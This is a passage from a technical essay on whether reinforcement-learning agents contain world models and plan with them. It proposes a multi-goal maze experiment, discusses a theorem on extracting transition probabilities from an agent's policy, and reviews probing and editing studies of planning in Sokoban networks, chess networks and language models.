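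Poor value estimates may also have held back Newt, which is based on TD-MPC2. Hansen and colleagues noticed that when Newt switched from demonstrations to learning by trial and error, planning at first performed worse than the policy network alone. They blamed an inaccurate value function, and kept the planner's choices close to the policy's for the first 12% of training. MR.Q's lead over Newt is therefore weak evidence that search doesn't help.

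### An experiment that would settle the question

To test which design gains more from added tasks, researchers could keep the dynamics fixed, increase the number of goals, and switch search on and off in the same agent. A simulated robot in one fixed maze would be enough, as long as it isn't shown the walls. Researchers could train agents on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 goals, with each set containing all the smaller ones. They would then test every agent on the goals it shares with the others and on a fixed group of goals that no agent trained on.

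Four agents are enough to separate prediction from search:

| Agent | Learns to predict | Searches in training | Searches in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | No | No | No |
| Policy with prediction | Yes | No | No |
| Search in the test | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Policy with prediction" and "search in the test" should use the same trained network, so any difference between their scores must come from search. "Search throughout" needs separate training because searching during training changes which situations the agent encounters and what its policy learns.

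All the agents should have the same total number of parameters, so "policy only" gets a larger policy and value function in place of a predictor. They should all receive the goal as input, learn from relabelled goals and use the same correction for overestimated values. The results should also include a policy large enough to use as much computing time as the planner.

The experiment needs two versions, one that fixes the total amount of data and one that fixes the amount per goal. If the total stays at a million steps, an agent with 256 goals has only about 3,900 steps per goal. If the number of steps per goal is fixed instead, agents with more goals see more of the maze. A planner that gains only in the first version probably copes better with scarce data for each goal, while one that gains only in the second may just have a better map.

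Training should sample equally from each goal's data. In Hansen and Wang's data, the 20 largest tasks contained 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, and sampling evenly by task reduced the model's errors. Researchers should also record how much of the maze the data covers.

Researchers should also compare goals placed together in one corner, where the routes overlap, with goals spread across the maze, where the routes more often require different moves at the same junction. A final control would give every goal its own maze. If the planner gains from sharing the dynamics across goals, that gain should mostly disappear in this control.

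The possible results have different implications:

| Result as the number of goals grows | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Policy only" keeps up with every other agent | A goal-conditioned policy shares enough without a model |
| Prediction helps more and more, but search adds nothing | Sharing predictive knowledge pays, and searching with it doesn't |
| Search helps by the same amount throughout | Search is useful, but not because many goals share one model |
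| Search helps more and more | The argument for combining a shared model with search is right for this environment |
| Search helps less and less | The policy learns to do without search as it practises more goals |

The experiment would need a moderate amount of computing. Three training runs for each combination of five numbers of goals and two data budgets, repeated five times, make 150 runs. EfficientZero-Multitask took about ten hours on two graphics processors to learn nine tasks. At that rate, the main experiment would need about 3,000 processor-hours, or roughly six days on 20 processors. Testing both arrangements of the goals would double this.

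If adding search didn't improve scores, the policy might still have learned to search inside its own network, as the Sokoban network did. It would be impossible to tell from scores alone.

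## Testing whether a trained agent holds a model and plans with it

An agent can hold a model without planning with it, so we need separate tests for a model and for planning.

### Recovering the walls from an agent's moves

In our original grid, where moves are deterministic, we can recover the wall map from the agent's moves. We put the agent in a cell and give it a neighbouring cell as its goal. An agent that always takes a shortest route moves straight to the goal if there is no wall in between, and in another direction if there is one. A wall could stand in 1,984 places, so 1,984 of these tests are enough to draw the whole map.

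The test works on the planner, which stores the map in memory. It works equally well on 1,024 separate tables of moves, which are used without comparing predicted outcomes. The tables contain the same information about the walls, spread over about 2.1 million bits.

### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues proved a more general result, which also covers actions with uncertain results. If an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximate transition function, with an error of at most

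$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate we get from the policy. The *depth* $n$ is the largest number of successive subgoals for which we can rely on the agent. The *failure rate* $\delta$ bounds how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal with at most $n$ successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable chance.

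For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 when the goal depth $n$ is 11, and about 0.07 when $n$ is 101. An unreliable agent must also encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With $\delta = 0.9$, the agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but the error is still at most about 0.07 when $n$ is 901.

The method for extracting a probability relies on goals that give the agent a choice:

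1. Pick a state, an action and a possible result, and a number of trials $m$.
2. Offer the agent two ways to succeed. It can move left first, then try the action $m$ times and get the chosen result at most $k$ times. Or it can move right first, then try the action $m$ times and get the result more than $k$ times.
3. Record the agent's first move, which shows which option it has chosen.
4. Repeat with larger values of $k$ until the agent switches from right to left. The estimate is $(k - \tfrac12)/m$.

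Each trial uses two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for its result. The first move adds another, so $m$ trials need a depth of $2m + 1$. A depth of 11 allows five trials, and a depth of 101 allows 50.

Suppose a move on the slippery grid reaches the intended cell 70% of the time. With 50 trials, the chances of the two options are:

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes |
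|---|---|---|
| 33 | 32% | 68% |
| 34 | 43% | 57% |
| 35 | 55% | 45% |
| 36 | 67% | 33% |

The best agent switches at $k = 35$, which gives an estimate of 0.69. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch there too, because it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least 90% as likely as the better one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 34, 35 or 36, so the estimate would be between 0.67 and 0.71. The error in this example is well below the bound.

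The agent doesn't have to carry out the trials, since only its first move matters. However, measuring a whole environment takes many questions. The slippery grid has four free probabilities for each of the 4,096 combinations of cell and move. If we know which results are possible and narrow down $k$ by halving the range, each probability takes up to six questions, and the whole grid takes up to about 98,000.

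### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. This version compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For example, an agent might have to choose between aiming for one success and aiming for three failures in a row. If the chance of success is 0.3, three failures in a row are more likely than one success, at 0.34, but four are less likely, at 0.24. An optimal agent would therefore choose three failures over one success, and one success over four failures. These two choices place the chance of success between 0.28 and 0.32.

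The experiment used agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the 10,000-step agents only slightly, to 0.031.

The remaining error probably comes mostly from the agents' training. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If we estimate a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials, we are typically off by about 0.03. We can't use deeper goals to recover information that the agent never learned.

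Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem predicts for more reliable agents. This makes the method more useful in practice, since few real agents are competent at every goal of a given depth.

However, all of these agents had an explicit model and planned with it. The extraction program received only their choices, so the experiment shows that the program can recover a model known to be there, but not how well the method would work on a network trained without an explicit model.

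### Immediate goals and random choices

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for these goals may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If two actions are equally likely to reach the goal, either is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%. A multi-step goal can reveal more because the agent's best choice can depend on how often one action will succeed, rather than on which of two actions is better.

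*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always has at least half the best chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 50 trials, the maximum error is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

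Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their environment. Surprisingly, this includes an agent to which every state looks the same. The extension works because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required trials, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. But it needs to know the relevant probability to make the right first move.

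An agent may not need a model if its goals refer only to what it observes. For example, when every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if the agent had to balance success against speed, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

The extension reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. The original proof uses goals with enormously many acceptable sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two acceptable sequences, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

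### What the theorem implies for the bit count

These results suggest a change to the comparison of description lengths. What follows is an inference from the theorem, which doesn't mention description length.

Suppose a policy takes $U$ bits and the extraction program takes $E$. Together they determine the transition function to the recovered precision. If the shortest description of that function at that precision takes $M$ bits, then $U + E \geq M$, so the policy must take at least $M - E$ bits. This holds for any design that meets the theorem's conditions, including a goal-conditioned network or a collection of tables. The extraction program doesn't have to grow with the environment, so in a large environment $E$ should be negligible.

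In the break-even formula, only the planner has to store the model's $M$ bits. But if the agent must be competent at enough multi-step goals, any rival has to store roughly as many bits, so the model's size no longer counts against search. The only other fixed part of the planner is the search program, which we put at 1,000 bits for the grid. The rival also needs a way to turn its knowledge into actions, which could take more or fewer bits than the search program.

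The inference is about storage. It doesn't show that training would find a planner more easily than a goal-conditioned policy, or that the planner would be worth its run-time computation.

It also depends on the precision of the recovered model. An error of up to ±0.07 lets us distinguish about seven values between 0 and 1, which takes just under three bits per probability. We used eight bits in the grid's tables, and to guarantee that precision for $P = 0.5$ with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound requires a depth of about 146,000. The bound requires even less knowledge of rare events. For a result with a probability of 0.01, it allows an error of 0.015 at $n = 101$, so the agent may not need to know that the result is possible. For deterministic transitions it allows no error, so the agent has to know those exactly.

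The goals the theorem requires are a more serious limit. Few training tasks resemble "make this move 50 times and slip at most 15 times". In a deterministic grid, ordinary goal cells are enough to reveal the walls, but if moves involve chance, an agent might reach every cell as reliably as possible even though its model has the wrong probabilities. Batra's two-state example shows how. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a robot trained to reach every room has an accurate model of how often its wheels slip.

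Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, as the 1,024 tables illustrate. To find out whether an agent plans, we have to examine how it chooses its actions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence that planning can emerge in training comes from model-free Sokoban networks, which run their three layers three times before every move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied one that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to help decide what to do.

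The first test used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the level, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's path. The probes did far better than ones given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

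The predictions for individual squares combined to form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate with each additional pass through the network.

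A probe might detect information that the network never uses, so they also edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with the range across the three layers.

| Edited plan | Edit based on trained probes | Edit based on random probes |
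|---|---|---|
| Path of the agent | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The edits changed the agent's behaviour over whole levels, which is good evidence that it was following the plans the probes had found. The representations of these plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism in more detail in another network with the same design. They found 59 channels that store the planned paths. Erasing what these channels stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four more separately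 trained networks.

Model-free training produced search in these networks, but the experiments don't test whether having many goals in one environment causes it. Every Sokoban level has a new layout, which the network receives as input, so it never has to store a map. The task is always to push boxes onto targets. The network's design also helps it search, because it can repeat its computations and its activations are laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

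### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero's neural network, which has no internal loop, shows evidence of looking ahead. The program normally combines the network with a tree search, but the network plays well on its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that, in puzzles that require calculation, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Activations on the square where that later move would end were unusually important to the network's choice of its first move.

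In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

The Leela result is weaker evidence than the Sokoban result that search can emerge without a planner. Leela trains on games played using tree search, and its network learns to predict how much of the search goes to each possible move. The network may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating a system that did.

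Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared in a middle layer but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead still worked normally, but the later layers were biased towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted that bias, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. If we had judged the network only by its answers, we might have concluded that it hadn't looked ahead.

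### Planned words in language models

Recent work has looked for evidence that language models plan the text they are about to write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal plan to cause the model to produce a particular word later and to shape the text leading up to that word. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes "accountant".

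The tests used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model consistently chose the right article. It had internal features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. Strengthening them where a model had failed made "an" more likely. In rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

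Other studies differ on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of models and found that probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of a couplet's first line, with a stronger signal in larger models. They then replaced these activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

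Probes alone would therefore have greatly overstated how much the models were planning at the line break. Even where the plan affects the output, the model is choosing a rhyme only a few words in advance. These experiments don't show it searching a world model by comparing the predicted results of different courses of action.

### Three tests of behaviour

Testing a network's behaviour takes less work than looking inside it, so it makes sense to start there. We can change only the goal, change only the map, or allow more computation. The table shows what we would expect from each design. We inferred these expectations from how the designs work, because no single experiment has compared all three this way.

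| Test | Lookup policy, with a table for each goal | Goal-conditioned policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal, same map | Has no table to follow | Succeeds if similar training goals needed similar moves | Succeeds if its model covers the route |
| New map, same goals | Keeps to the old route | Keeps to the old route, unless it has learned to use a map that it receives as input | Changes route once its model includes the change |
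| More computation | Doesn't change | Doesn't change, unless it can repeat its computations | Improves until its search is good enough |

### Changing only the goal

An agent that reaches a new goal without further training is retargetable, in johnswentworth's sense, but this doesn't show that it plans. Schaul and colleagues' goal-conditioned policy did this too, reaching goals in a room where it had never been given one during training.

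A better test uses goals for which generalising from nearby goals gives the wrong answer. In the grid, we could train the agent on goals in front of a long wall but never on goals just behind it, and still let it explore both sides. A policy that treats neighbouring cells as similar goals would tend to go to the wrong side of the wall, while a planner with the right map would go round it.

An agent can fail this test even if it plans with a model. If each goal has an arbitrary label, such as "cell 517", the agent can't know what an unfamiliar label means. We should give the goal as coordinates or an image, in the same form as the states the agent has observed. The agent may also fail because its search is too limited. *IMWM* (2026) describes planners that had the true dynamics but still couldn't find a good sequence of actions within their search budget.

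### Changing only the map

We could test how an agent responds to a changed map by opening a door that creates a shortcut. This is better than closing a door, because an agent can sometimes get around a closed door by wandering until it finds another way. An agent that ignores the new shortcut still reaches the goal, but takes a longer route than necessary.

If the agent can't see the walls, we should let it pass through the new door once, then give it many goals. A planner that updates its map should immediately take the shortcut whenever it helps, while a goal-conditioned policy would normally need more training. We can measure the difference by counting how many routes improve after that one pass.

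If the agent sees the whole map, success is harder to interpret, because a policy trained on many layouts might have learned a rule, such as following the nearest wall, that works in most mazes without planning. The test mazes should include some where such rules lead to a dead end. Bush and colleagues give examples from Sokoban in which the network changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared mid-level, and the probes showed the new route forming.

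A new map may also require causal knowledge that a new goal doesn't. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can handle every goal in one environment without knowing which of two related quantities causes the other, because it only has to predict them together. If the environment changes in a way that directly affects one quantity, the agent needs to know the causal direction to predict what happens to the other. Without that knowledge, it could fail after the change even if it planned well before.

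### Allowing more computation

A planner should choose better actions if it has more time to search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that planners working with compressed images succeeded more often when they considered more sequences of actions, and when they replanned during the task instead of planning only once.

The best use of additional computation depends on the task. On Push-T, a single large search of 9,000 sequences succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for several small searches that covered 1,920 sequences in total. In a maze, the small searches did better, succeeding 89.6% of the time compared with 77.1% for the large search. A test that adds computation in only one way could therefore underestimate what the planner gains.

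If a network has no separate planner, we can repeat its first observation so that it runs several more times before it acts. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 4.7% improvement in the Sokoban network's solve rate when it received the first observation ten times. But a recurrent network could also use the extra time for something other than planning, such as locating the boxes more accurately. Conversely, a planner may gain nothing from extra time if the task is so easy that its search has already finished. Chang and colleagues found that more search can even make an agent worse if its value function has errors.

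How the improvement varies with distance to the goal is more informative than the average improvement. The marking procedure in our grid extends its numbers by one step on each pass, so after ten passes it can find routes only to goals within ten steps. If a network has learned a similar procedure, additional passes should help mainly with distant goals, and the distance it can handle should increase with the number of passes. A network that uses the additional passes to identify its surroundings more accurately should improve on nearby goals as well.

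### Editing the map inside the agent

If an agent keeps the map in its activations, we can combine these tests with an intervention. Bush and colleagues edited an agent's plan for one level and showed that the agent followed its plans. To test whether many goals share one model, we could edit a wall in the agent's map instead. We could record the agent's activations in the grid with and without the wall, find the part that differs, and copy that part from one run into the other while the agent pursues various goals.

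If one edit changes the route to every goal the wall affects, the agent uses the same representation of the wall for all of them. If each goal needs its own edit, the agent has stored the wall's effects separately for each goal.

A goal-conditioned policy could also share one representation of the wall across goals without searching, so it also matters when each planned move changes. If the agent searches as the marking procedure does, the edit should change the planned moves near the wall first, then those further away on later passes. If the policy has learned the effects of walls directly, all the planned moves could change at once.
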